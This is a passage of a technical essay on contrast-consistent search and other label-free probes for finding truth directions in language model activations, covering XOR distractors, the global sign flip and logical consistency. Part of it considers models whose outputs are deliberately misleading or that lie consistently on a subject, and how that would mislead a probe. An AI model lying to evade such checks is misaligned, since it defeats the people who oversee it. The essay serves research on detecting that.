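| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,999 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | about 3,600 |
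| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 4,680 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | about 8,070 |

With twice as many questions as dimensions, a linear probe can still give exactly half of all labellings. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) states the same result differently: as randomly labelled points are added, a boundary through the origin can be expected to separate about twice as many as there are dimensions. Larger datasets reduce the share of labellings that a linear probe can give, but not the number.

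These figures are upper bounds on the number of minimisers. Some of the labellings may not reach a loss near zero, because a probe can put the two outputs of every pair in the right order without bringing them close to 1 and 0. The differences may also not be in general position, which would reduce the number of labellings and, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes, make the exact number harder to determine. Even so, differences that filled only 50 dimensions would leave up to about 390 bits undetermined for 5,000 questions.

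The number of labellings a linear probe can give depends on how the differences are arranged. If every difference were either a vector t or −t, depending on the correct answer, a probe could give only the true labelling and its reversal, in any number of dimensions. In a real model, we might expect each difference to be t or −t plus a small variation. To give Alice's answers, a probe would then have to ignore t and put very large weights on the small variations. Cover's formula counts such a labelling just like any other, so the 3,600 bits do not measure how many false labellings a probe with moderate weights could produce. That number depends on what the model represents.

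### Why centring leaves Alice's opinion in place

A linear probe can easily find at least some false labellings. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then trained 50 CCS probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, while many of the probes predicted the random word with 100% accuracy. Both texts in a pair contain the same random word, so these probes must have used the XOR of the random word and the answer word ("positive" or "negative").

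A linear probe can detect the XOR of two yes-or-no features only if the model represents that combination along a third direction. If the model represents just the two features, each along its own direction, the four possible combinations form the corners of a rectangle. XOR groups opposite corners together, and no straight line separates one pair from the other.

The effect of centring is easiest to see with +1 and −1 in place of yes and no. Let a be Alice's opinion and v the answer word. Their product av is +1 when the two match and −1 when they don't, so it carries the same information as the XOR. Suppose that the activations are

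φ(x) = a·A + v·V + av·M

where A, V and M are three directions. If Alice says yes as often as no, the terms with a average out. The mean over the "Yes" texts is V and the mean over the "No" texts is −V. After centring, the activations are

φ̃(x) = a·A + av·M

The answer word is gone, but its product with Alice's opinion remains. The two texts of a pair differ by 2a·M, because a·A is the same in both and cancels. A probe along M therefore gives Alice's labelling.

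If a is instead the correct answer, then av is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and M is a truth direction. CCS relies on this product remaining in the activations after centring. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, remarked that it is unclear how further normalisation could remove the distractor without also removing what CCS is supposed to find.

### Do models represent XORs linearly?

Sam Marks, who had studied how models represent true and false statements, did not believe that a model would have a direction like M for a random word, because the combination of "Banana" with "positive" has no meaning that would help to predict text. He also objected to the more general idea that models represent ab, the XOR of any two features a and b. If they did, a probe trained to detect a on texts where b is always +1 would learn to use both a and ab, which are identical on those texts, with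 a score such as a + ab. On texts where b is −1, the score would be a − a = 0, and the probe would do no better than guessing. In practice, however, probes often work on new kinds of text.

Shah expected the direction for a to be more prominent than the one for ab. If a contributes twice as much as ab, the score is 2a + ab, which has the same sign as a for either value of b. Shah also suggested that a model might compute XORs because, with a, b and their XOR along three separate directions, later layers can read any yes-or-no function of a and b from a weighted sum. He presented this as a guess about a common pattern, not a law for every pair of features.

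Marks ran experiments in 2024 to disprove Shah's claim, but concluded that it was correct. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, and 3,000 statements about the locations of cities. Half the statements contained "not", and each had "Alice:" or "Bob:" placed in front at random. A linear probe could tell, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" was true (the XOR of the two). Marks then centred the model's activations separately for statements with and without "not", as CCS does with its two groups of texts. After that, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR.

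Marks measured the accuracies on a fifth of the statements, which were kept out of training. This is essential because the model has 5,120 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of the 2,400 training statements. To check whether high dimension alone could explain the result, Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment. The XOR probe then did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by computing "Alice or not", since "or" agrees with XOR in three of the four cases. So the XOR direction comes from what the model learned in training, although Marks had no satisfying explanation for it. Another researcher, using a different model and product reviews, reported only 75% on an XOR in a preliminary attempt.

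The XOR was much less prominent than the features it combined. "Contains not" and "starts with Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components of the activations, while their XOR became visible only after the fifth. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar difference in a toy network. A linear readout could recover both a single feature and an XOR, but the weight vector for the XOR was about 2.4 times as long. Training usually penalises large weights, which would favour the single feature and could explain why probes carry over to new texts better than Marks's argument predicts.

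The penalty on large weights doesn't protect CCS, which already excludes single features such as Alice's opinion. The penalty would help only if the model represented "this text is true" as a basic feature and Alice's agreement with the answer word as a by-product.

In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem reported a more natural XOR direction. Replicating a 2024 result by other researchers, they found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2-7b using statements about cities. One separates true statements from false ones, and another separates statements with a negation from those without. The third shows whether a statement would be true with any negation removed, which is the XOR of the other two properties.

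The number of candidates depends heavily on how many features the model combines. If it represents N features of the questions and the XOR of each with the answer word, there are N candidate labellings for CCS. If it also represents XORs of three or more features, "Alice XOR Banana" becomes a candidate, and the number rises to 2ᴺ − 1. For 20 features, that is more than a million instead of 20. Shah thought XORs of several features were probably too weak or too useless for models to represent, and Marks's experiments tested only XORs of pairs.

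### Burns's few truth-like features

Burns argued in 2022 that there would be few false solutions. He reasoned that on a typical question, a future model might compute whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true. Computing what Bill Gates would think would be of little use unless the prompt called for it. Burns expected that a method like CCS could list all the truth-like features in a model, and that picking the right one would then take one to three more bits of information. He thought that even needing 10 bits, enough to pick from about a thousand candidates, would probably make little difference. He hoped to find those bits without labels, for example with questions on which people have no opinion.

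The 3,600 bits from Cover's formula do not contradict this, because they include labellings that the model doesn't represent. Testing this requires actual activations. Roger ran such a test in 2023, using an idea that came from Nora Belrose and that Roger named Recursive CCS. The method trains a CCS probe, then a second whose weight vector must be orthogonal to the first, then a third that must be orthogonal to both, and so on, so that no probe reuses an earlier direction.

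Roger restricted the experiment to datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On UnifiedQA, accuracy was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second, and it fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Roger concluded that the model has at least 20 truth-like directions. Since sums of these directions often work too, choosing the right combination would take at least 20 bits.

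Burns objected that 20 directions need not give 20 different sets of answers. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many boundaries fit between them. Roger gave a simple example in the discussion that followed. Suppose every true text has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier on its own, so all the coordinates give the same labelling even though they are orthogonal to each other.

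The first two probes are 92% and 91% accurate, so they are wrong on 8% and 9% of the questions. They can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 17% of the questions. Alice's labelling, by comparison, differs from the truth on half of them. A direction that tracked something unrelated to truth would have lowered accuracy towards 50%, and the average over 20 rounds shows no large drop. On these datasets, which contained no added distractor, the result therefore fits Burns's hypothesis better than it first appears to. The test cannot distinguish between features that agree on ordinary questions but differ on hard ones, such as "true" and "what a person would say".

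Roger also trained CCS from ten random starting points on the same dataset and got similar directions, at least on datasets where CCS was accurate. He regarded a cosine similarity of 0.4 as already quite large; two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Training thus keeps returning to roughly the same part of the space, even though at least 19 other directions would do almost as well. This doesn't show whether those other directions would give different answers. On Farquhar and colleagues' "Banana" prompts, changing the starting point was enough to change the probe's predictions.

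In another experiment, Roger removed the direction in the activations that runs from the mean of the false texts to the mean of the true texts. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels. Burns took this as a sign that there is "functionally one" truth-like feature. However, a commenter produced the same effect with artificial data that had two separately informative dimensions, and suggested that it may reflect linear algebra more than language models. Removing that direction gives the two groups the same mean, so a linear classifier usually can't separate them well.

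Untrained probes with random weights also averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of this comes from the scoring, which uses whichever assignment of true and false gives the higher accuracy. But a random direction can only beat 50% by that much if the difference between true and false texts is large compared with the other differences among the texts. Burns took this result as further evidence that accurate directions are prominent, but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. According to *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), more recent research also suggests that truthfulness takes up several dimensions of activation space. If so, 20 orthogonal probes could all be detecting parts of one concept.

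### Counting the contrasts in a dataset

Schouten and Bloem developed a more direct way to see how many features a set of contrast pairs brings out. The two texts of a pair should have opposite values along a good direction, so that their sum varies little and their difference varies a lot, relative to how much the activations vary along that direction overall. They turned this into an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that returns a full set of orthogonal directions, each with a number for how strongly the pairs contrast along it. The calculation has no random starting point.

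If a dataset isolates a single feature, one number should be much larger than the rest. This was true of Amazon product reviews, where all 30 CCS probes with different random starts reached 94% accuracy. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the numbers declined gradually and CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Across the nine datasets, CCS was unreliable on the same ones where no single number stood out. The spread between random starts therefore seems to come largely from datasets that contain more than one contrast.

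COPA tests everyday reasoning about causes and effects. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, and the contrast pair ends with "choice 1" or "choice 2". CCS had a median accuracy of 55% on COPA and never exceeded 68%. Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the strongest contrast along the leading direction. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the option that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the option that they were gracious scored −2.3. The direction was tracking whether the chosen option was unpleasant or pleasant, not whether it was correct. It gave the correct answer 53% of the time, while the runner-up direction, which had a weaker contrast, did so 70% of the time.

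## Which cluster is true

Suppose a method avoids every distractor and groups the questions correctly. In the four-question example, it puts Q1 and Q3 in one group and Q2 and Q4 in the other. This still leaves two possible labellings, the true one (1, 0, 1, 0) and its opposite (0, 1, 0, 1). Choosing between them takes only one bit of information, but every answer depends on it. If the grouping is 99% accurate, the wrong choice makes 99% of the answers wrong. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected accuracy of 50%, however good the grouping is.

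### Negating a linear probe

A linear probe computes p(x) = σ(w·φ̃(x) + b), and the sigmoid has the property that σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Replacing w with −w and b with −b therefore gives

σ(−w·φ̃(x) − b) = 1 − σ(w·φ̃(x) + b) = 1 − p(x)

for every text at once. The averaged prediction p̃(q) becomes 1 − p̃(q), so every answer changes. This is the global flip.

Restricting the class of probes can rule out per-question flips but not the global flip, because a linear probe with negated weights is still a linear probe. Adding questions doesn't help either, since the flip reverses the new answers too.

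The symmetric loss stays the same, as it does when a single question is flipped, and any change in the original loss does not depend on which text is true.

### Principal components, k-means and a lemma from 2026

Other label-free methods leave the same choice open. PCA on the differences Δᵢ looks for the unit vector w that maximises

(w·Δ₁)² + (w·Δ₂)² + … + (w·Δₙ)²

Squaring removes the sign, so w and −w score equally well, and details of the calculation determine which one a program returns. The eigenvalue method of Schouten and Bloem has the same ambiguity, because if v solves the equation Mv = λv, so does −v.

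Two-cluster k-means divides points into two groups to minimize the total squared distance from each point to its group's mean. This total depends only on how the points are grouped, so swapping which group is called "true" doesn't change it. Burns and colleagues also searched for a direction along which the differences form two separate humps. Reversing that direction mirrors the distribution, which still has two humps.

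Vicidomini proved in 2026 that labels make no difference to an axis found in this way, except for its sign. For each pair of sentences, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two activation vectors, and let sᵢ be 1 if the first sentence is the true one and −1 if the second is. The vector from the false sentence to the true one is then

dᵢ = sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

The axis is the top direction in a singular value decomposition of these vectors, a calculation closely related to PCA. It depends only on the sum of the matrices

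dᵢdᵢᵀ = sᵢ²(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ)ᵀ = (aᵢ − bᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ)ᵀ

The label has disappeared, because sᵢ² is 1 either way. Someone could scramble the labels within every pair and still get the same axis.

The lemma is useful because it replaces one unknown label per pair with a single unknown sign. Vicidomini's main set has 45 pairs of well-known facts, which could be labelled in 2⁴⁵ ways, and all of them give the same axis. But the lemma also implies that the calculation cannot determine which end of the axis means true. Vicidomini chose the end using labels on some of the pairs and tested the result on the others. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, a random true sentence scored higher than a random false one 93.8% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

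Vicidomini also repeated the whole procedure with true and false randomly swapped within pairs. The average AUC was 0.588 instead of 0.5, because the procedure picked the best of 29 layers. Using labels even just to choose a layer can make a useless probe look slightly informative.

### Scoring with the better orientation

Reporting the higher accuracy of the two orientations, as Burns and colleagues did, uses the test labels. To see how much it adds, take a method that tosses a coin for each of n questions. If K answers are correct, the reported score is the larger of K/n and (n − K)/n. On average this is about

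50% + 1/√(2πn)

| Test questions | Average score of coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 4 | 68.8% |
| 10 | 62.3% |
| 100 | 54.0% |
| 400 | 52.0% |

(The values for 4 and 10 questions are exact, since the approximation is less accurate there.)

Most of the 2022 datasets had 1,000 examples, with 40% used for testing, so coin tosses would score about 52%. CCS averaged 71.2%, which is too high for this kind of luck to explain. However, that average applies only if the user already knows the right orientation, and a user who doesn't may get 28.8% instead.

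Choosing the orientation separately for each test set can also hide a probe that reverses from one kind of text to another. Vicidomini found that an axis fitted to sentences without "not" had an AUC of 0.981 on new sentences of the same kind, but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false sentences above true ones. Under the better-orientation rule, the 0.079 would become 0.921, and the axis would seem to work on both.

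More recently, Canavan and colleagues (2026) also chose whichever orientation gave the higher AUC for their fully label-free probes. Schouten and Bloem evidently did not choose the better orientation on the test set, since some of their CCS probes scored as low as 45%, and flipping a probe with that score would have given 55%.

### Untrained probes

A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of untrained probes rather than with chance, because even a random direction in activation space can carry information about truth. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, for example, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

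If the orientation had been fixed in advance, the average accuracy would have been 50% on every dataset, because a random weight vector w is as likely as its negation −w, and their accuracies add up to 100%. All 25 extra points therefore come from choosing the orientation. On coin tosses, the same choice adds only two points.

A simple model gives an idea of how much true and false texts must differ for this to happen. Suppose each Δᵢ is t or −t, depending on the correct answer, plus normally distributed variation spread over many directions. Let s be the share of the total variance that comes from t. With the better orientation, random probes then average

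50% + arcsin(√s)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. They reach 60% if truth accounts for a tenth of the variance, and 75% if it accounts for half. Real activations won't fit this model exactly, but it shows how a probe that has learned nothing can score well above chance.

Roger recommended random probes as the baseline for future work, and Collin Burns agreed. Burns also pointed out that CCS still did much better than random probes. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy, for example, cuts errors by a factor of five. Canavan and colleagues included random probes among their baselines.

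### Finding the false group with "and"

In practice, people could identify the true cluster by checking a few questions whose answers they know. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to identify it without those answers, provided that the model can also evaluate compound statements.

If a method puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, even if we don't know which of the two is true.

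Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" from Q1 in group A and "22+59=237" from Q2 in group B.

| Statement | If A is the true group | If B is the true group |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals (in A) | true | false |
| 22+59=237 (in B) | false | true |
| Cats are mammals and 22+59=237 | false, so it belongs in B | false, so it belongs in A |
| Cats are mammals or 22+59=237 | true, so it belongs in A | true, so it belongs in B |

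The experimenter now runs the "and" sentence through the model and applies the probe to its activations. The group the sentence lands in is the false one. As a check, the "or" sentence should land in the other group.

Errors in the original grouping do little harm. Suppose the method puts 71% of the statements in the right group, half the statements are true, and the errors are independent. A conjunction of statements from different groups is true only if both statements are true, which happens in 0.71 × 0.29, or about 21%, of cases. The other 79% are false, as the method assumes.

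The experimenter can also take a majority vote over many conjunctions. If each conjunction independently has a 60% chance of landing in the false group, a vote over 101 of them gives the right orientation about 98% of the time. But voting can't correct a systematic error, such as a probe that reverses on compound sentences. In that case, adding conjunctions only makes the wrong orientation look more certain.

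When the grouping is right, every conjunction that joins a statement from one group to a statement from the other is false. Centring a set that contains only these conjunctions would therefore remove the trace of falsehood, as it does when every answer is no. One remedy is to add conjunctions of statements from the same group. With equal numbers of the four combinations (A and A, A and B, B and A, B and B), a quarter of the conjunctions are true, and centring leaves some of the difference between true and false conjunctions in place.

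### Why the meaning of "and" matters

The conjunction method assumes that the experimenter knows which word means "and". Logic alone doesn't provide this knowledge. The table shows what happens to "and" when we swap true and false everywhere.

| x | y | x and y | x, swapped | y, swapped | Result, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
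| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

The last three columns are the truth table for "or". Swapping true and false likewise turns "or" into "and", while "not" stays the same. Classical logic is therefore unchanged if we swap both true with false and "and" with "or", a property logicians call duality.

It also explains why contrast pairs can't settle the orientation. They rely only on negation, and "not" works the same way in both versions.

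Suppose an unfamiliar language has a connecting word "ka", which means either "and" or "or". Whenever a speaker uses "ka" to join a statement from group A to one from group B, the combined statement is in group B. Either "ka" means "and" and B is the false group, or "ka" means "or" and B is the true group. Further sentences with "ka" or "not" fit both interpretations equally well.

In English, we can tell which cluster is true because we know the meaning of one common word. That meaning is much easier to get than correct answers to questions that nobody can check, but it is still knowledge of the language, which consistency alone does not provide.

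A rule used by Wen and colleagues can also settle which cluster is true. For mathematics problems, it forbids labelling two different answers to the same problem "True". Suppose the candidates for 22+59 are 81, 237 and 90. The correct labels are true, false, false. Flipping them gives false, true, true, which breaks the rule because 237 and 90 are both labelled true. The outside information here is that a problem has at most one correct answer.

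The rule can tell the true labels from their reversal only if some question has at least two wrong answers among the candidates. Canavan and colleagues filtered the same collection of solutions so that each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and on such data both the true labels and their reversal obey the rule. The same happens with comparisons. Wen and colleagues require that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are not both labeled true, and if one is labeled true and the other false, swapping the labels still meets this requirement.

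### Does one probe work on compound sentences?

The conjunction method also requires the probe to treat compound sentences like simple ones, so that a false conjunction falls on the same side as an ordinary false statement.

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Another researcher tested CCS on compound sentences more extensively, with about 500 evaluations on Llama 2 70B (2023) and Llama 3 70B (2024). Each compound joined two answers to the same TruthfulQA question with "and" or "or". TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table gives the average accuracy of CCS probes trained only on single answers, with untrained random probes for comparison.

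| Tested on | Llama 2, CCS | Llama 2, random | Llama 3, CCS | Llama 3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Answers joined by "and" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers joined by "or" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Accuracy hardly falls between single answers (75.9%) and conjunctions (74.8%), but this supports the conjunction method only if the probes kept the same orientation for both. Random probes can average well above 50% only if the scoring uses labels to choose their orientation. If the orientation was chosen separately for each kind of sentence, the 74.8% doesn't show that it carried over. A probe that was right on 75.9% of the single answers and, with the same orientation, on only 25.2% of the conjunctions would have produced the same figures. To test the conjunction method, one would have to choose the orientation on single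 answers and keep it for the conjunctions.

Vicidomini's axis reversed on negated sentences, so this is a real possibility. We would need experiments to find out whether adding "and" ever has a similar effect, and the answer could vary from model to model.

Probes trained on conjunctions differed considerably from those trained on single answers, at least on Llama 2, the older model. Of the questions where a probe trained on single answers got every example right, probes trained on conjunctions also got every example right on only 36% for Llama 2, compared with 78% for Llama 3. The conjunction method does not involve retraining, but the low figure for Llama 2 suggests that the two kinds of sentence may not share one clear truth direction in that model.

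Probes trained with correct labels reached about 97% on both kinds of compound answer, so both models contained the information needed to judge them. The low scores for "or" may arise because "A or B" sometimes excludes the case in which both are true. This should matter less in the method of Burns and colleagues, where exactly one of the two statements is meant to be true, so the compound is true under either meaning of "or".

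More recent models still handle some combinations better than others. Junias and Pacheco (2026) had models judge pairs of commonsense statements joined in different ways. The models did reasonably well with "and" and moderately well with "or", but much worse when negation was involved. The study tested the models' answers, not their activations, but it supports using "and" for the main test and "or" only as a check.

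### The model's own "true" and "false"

A simpler approach is to ask the model directly. We collect its answers to the unlabelled questions and choose the orientation of the two groups that agrees with more of those answers. This relies on two pieces of outside information: what "yes" or "true" means, and that the model answers most of these questions correctly.

The answers can be quite unreliable without spoiling the choice. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers in front of their prompts, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On the question-answering model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated zero-shot fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS remained accurate, at 83.8%. If the errors of the two methods were independent, the correctly oriented probe would agree with the model on

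0.709 × 0.838 + 0.291 × 0.162 ≈ 64%

of the questions. The reversed probe would agree on only 36%. With 400 questions, there would be almost no risk of picking the wrong one.

This choice is less reliable with weaker models. On GPT-J, calibrated zero-shot averaged 56.0% and CCS 61.7%. The same calculation gives 51.4% agreement between them, so comparing their answers to 400 questions would identify the correct orientation only about 71% of the time. More unlabelled questions would make the choice more reliable, as long as the model's answers stay better than chance.

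The approach fails if the model answers most of the questions falsely. This is a problem because Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when a model's outputs are deliberately misleading. Occasional lies would not change the orientation, but if a model lied consistently about one subject, the probe would be read backwards on that subject. One could instead choose the orientation on subjects where the model has no reason to lie, but then the same axis and sign must also apply to the subjects where it might.

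Wen and colleagues' method uses the meanings of "True" and "False" that the model learned in pretraining. They ask the model to complete "I think this Claim is" with one of the two words, and search for labels that the model can predict from one another, starting with a few random labels, typically eight. Mutual prediction alone would not necessarily exclude a global flip, in which every label is reversed, because a model shown many reversed examples might learn to continue the pattern. The pretrained meanings can make the correct labels easier to predict than the reversed ones.

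The experiment with pairs of blog posts gives some evidence that this works. Its only logical rule was the one for comparisons, which both orientations satisfy. The method reached 80% accuracy rather than 20%, so the orientation must have come from how the model interpreted the prompt's wording. This is a weaker guarantee than a rule that excludes the reversal, because it depends on the model and the wording.

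### A known majority

If we know that most of the statements in a dataset are true, or that most answers are yes, we can call the larger group the true one. This requires no individual labels, but we do need to know something about how the dataset was made. It wouldn't have helped with the datasets of Burns and colleagues, because they balanced the two answers. With contrast pairs, the majority has to be among the questions rather than the texts, because each pair contains one true text and one false text.

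Centring weakens this kind of evidence. In the earlier example with 90% yes answers, centring leaves the true "Yes" texts at 0.2 along the truth direction and the false ones at −1.8. Without any other variation, classifying the texts by sign would still put 90% of the questions in one group and 10% in the other. But if their positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of the true texts fall below zero, and the larger group contains only 59% of the questions. This is still enough to choose the right orientation in a large dataset, although many of the answers will be wrong. If every answer is yes, the "Yes" texts are centred on zero and neither group is expected to be larger.

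Because calibrated zero-shot always splits its answers equally, it removes the difference in group size completely, whatever the original proportions.

The means μ+ and μ− still contain the evidence that centring removes. If the correct answer is usually yes, μ+ lies further towards the true end of the axis than μ−. We could find the axis using centred activations and compare the two means along it. However, the means also differ because one set of texts ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The comparison works only if this difference in wording shifts the means little along the truth axis, and the size of that shift is hard to know without labels.

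When one class is a very large majority, the orientation is easy to choose, but the axis that separates the classes can be harder to find. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for separating safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples had an AUC above 0.75, even when the test labels were used to choose the orientation of the fully label-free probes. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B version.

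## Whether stronger logical consistency singles out truth

Negation is a weak test of consistency because it connects each statement only to its own opposite. Ordinary reasoning relies on many more connections between statements. Anyone who accepts that the Sun is larger than the Earth must reject that it is smaller, and anyone who accepts both "A" and "if A, then B" must accept B. Perhaps a method that checked all these connections would single out truth.

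Such checks do exclude a great many false labellings, and the simplest of them make it easy to count how many.

### Constraints as equations over 0 and 1

Write xᵢ for the answer to question i, either 1 or 0. Two questions may be related so that they must have the same answer, or opposite answers. Both relations are linear equations if we use an arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0:

same answer: xᵢ + xⱼ = 0
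opposite answers: xᵢ + xⱼ = 1

Addition in this arithmetic is the XOR from earlier, and the usual rules of linear algebra apply. If the equations don't contradict each other, each independent equation (one that doesn't follow from the others) halves the number of solutions. With n questions and r independent equations, 2ⁿ⁻ʳ labellings remain, so the number of open bits falls from n to n − r.

We can try this by adding two questions to the original four. Q5 is "Is the Sun larger than the Earth?", which must have the opposite answer to Q4 (assuming the two aren't the same size). Q6 is "Is Paris a French city?", which must have the same answer as Q3. A method could enforce these relations by adding two terms to the loss, [p̃(Q4) + p̃(Q5) − 1]² and [p̃(Q3) − p̃(Q6)]². Six questions have 64 labellings, all of which can reach a CCS loss of zero. Only 16 of them also make both new terms zero.

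A list of coin tosses has a one-in-four chance of satisfying two independent equations of this kind, and about a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying 20. A random word like "Banana", which varies from prompt to prompt, would therefore probably fail one of the first few. Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods using more structure than negation could avoid such trivial distractors.

But 16 is also the number of ways to label the original four questions. Each new question added one unknown and one equation, so Q1 to Q4 are as unconstrained as before. Alice can still be wrong about Paris and remain consistent, as long as she gets two answers about it wrong. Her answers to the six questions are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

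To narrow down the original answers, we need equations that connect the original questions to each other.

| Equations | Labellings left | Open bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| Q1 and Q3 have the same answer | 8 | 3 |
| Also, Q1 and Q2 have opposite answers | 4 | 2 |
| Also, Q2 and Q4 have the same answer | 2 | 1 |

The first equation already excludes Alice, and the last two labellings are the truth and its complete reversal. However, we can't deduce from logic alone that "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in France?" have the same answer. Someone has to know this, and it provides one bit of information, as much as a correct label for one of the two questions. More equations of this kind can't distinguish the truth from its reversal, because flipping both answers adds 1 twice, which leaves their sum modulo 2 unchanged.

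Other connections remove less than one bit of uncertainty. If Paris is in France, it is in Europe, so a yes to the first question requires a yes to the second. This excludes one of the four combinations of answers, and the three that remain reduce the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.58. The connection also relies on a fact of geography, that Paris is in the European part of France.

### Every possible world is consistent

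Statements are logically independent if logic allows every combination of truth values for them. Take any labelling v of such statements, whether it is right or wrong, and work out the value of each compound statement from its parts:

v(not A) = 1 − v(A)
v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B)
v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) − v(A) × v(B)

These three rules use ordinary arithmetic. Given values for the basic statements, they assign exactly one value to every compound, however long, and no compound can conflict with its parts. The rules also support inference. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". If A has the value 1, the third rule gives this compound the value of B, so anyone who accepts A and the conditional also accepts B.

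Philosophers call a complete assignment of this kind a possible world. With n independent statements there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, all of them consistent. The table shows three of the 16 worlds for the original questions, with some compound statements.

| Statement | Truth | Alice | Every basic answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: Cats are mammals | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q2: 22+59=237 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q3: Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 0 |
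| Q4: The Sun is smaller than the Earth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q1 and Q3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q1 and Q2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q2 or Q4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| If Q3, then Q2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding compounds makes the test look much stricter than it is. With 100 compounds, the four questions become 104, and only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings is consistent. But there are still 16 consistent labellings, one for each way of answering the original four questions.

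The last column differs from a global flip. "Q1 and Q2" is false in both the true world and the reversed one, but a global flip would make it true. The conjunction method can therefore detect a global flip, but the reversed world passes its test. Someone who believed in the reversed world would be wrong about every basic fact but would reason correctly from those errors. Negating a linear probe gives only a global flip, so the reversed world is an alternative to the true world only if the model represents it separately, for instance when it writes as a character who gets everything backwards.

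Mathematics is a partial exception to this limit. Q2 is independent of the other questions under the logic of "not", "and" and "or" alone. Once we add the rules of arithmetic, 22+59 has to be 81, which excludes Alice's world and leaves 8 of the 16. In general, consistency with a set of axioms settles every question that the axioms can prove or refute, but mathematical axioms don't settle where Paris is. Someone also has to supply the axioms as truths, and checking consistency with them then amounts to doing the mathematics.

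### Coherent probabilities are mixtures of worlds

A probe outputs probabilities, and the laws of probability constrain these less strictly than logical consistency constrains truth values. By a lemma due to Bruno de Finetti, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, the coherent probability assignments are exactly the mixtures, or weighted averages, of possible worlds.

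For a finite number of basic statements, one can see why as follows. Describe each world w by one long conjunction that gives the answer to every basic question, and let λ(w) be the probability of that conjunction. Exactly one of these descriptions is true, so the weights λ(w) add up to one. Any statement A is true in some worlds and false in the others, and its probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true:

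P(A) = sum over all worlds w of λ(w) × v_w(A)

where v_w(A) is the value of A in world w. Conversely, every mixture is coherent, because each world in it obeys the rules and averaging preserves them.

If the true world has a weight of 0.7 and Alice's has 0.3, the four questions have probabilities of 1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0. "Q2 or Q3" is true in both worlds, so its probability is 1. This equals 0.3 + 0.7 minus the probability of "Q2 and Q3", which is 0.

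Coherence alone therefore allows all 16 worlds and every mixture of them. A mixture of different worlds gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to any question on which they disagree, so adding a confidence term rules out the mixtures but leaves the 16 worlds tied.

Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion by a different route. For any property P that a sentence x might have, such as being commonly believed,

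Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

"True and commonly believed" and its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", have probabilities that add up to one, as those of truth and falsehood do. They argue that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but "will not come close to isolating truth".

The equation proves a little less than it seems to. "True and commonly believed" is 0 for the sentence about goldfish memory, which few people believe, and also 0 for its negation, which is false. A probe that applied the property to both sentences would have a CCS loss of 1. To get a loss of zero, it has to combine the property with the negation, as in the XOR construction. The conclusion still holds, because the answers that "true and commonly believed" gives to the basic questions form a possible world like any other.

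Majority opinion shows what a stronger test can exclude. Suppose three people have the following views on two statements.

| | A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carol | yes | no | no | yes |
| Dan | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Share who agree | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

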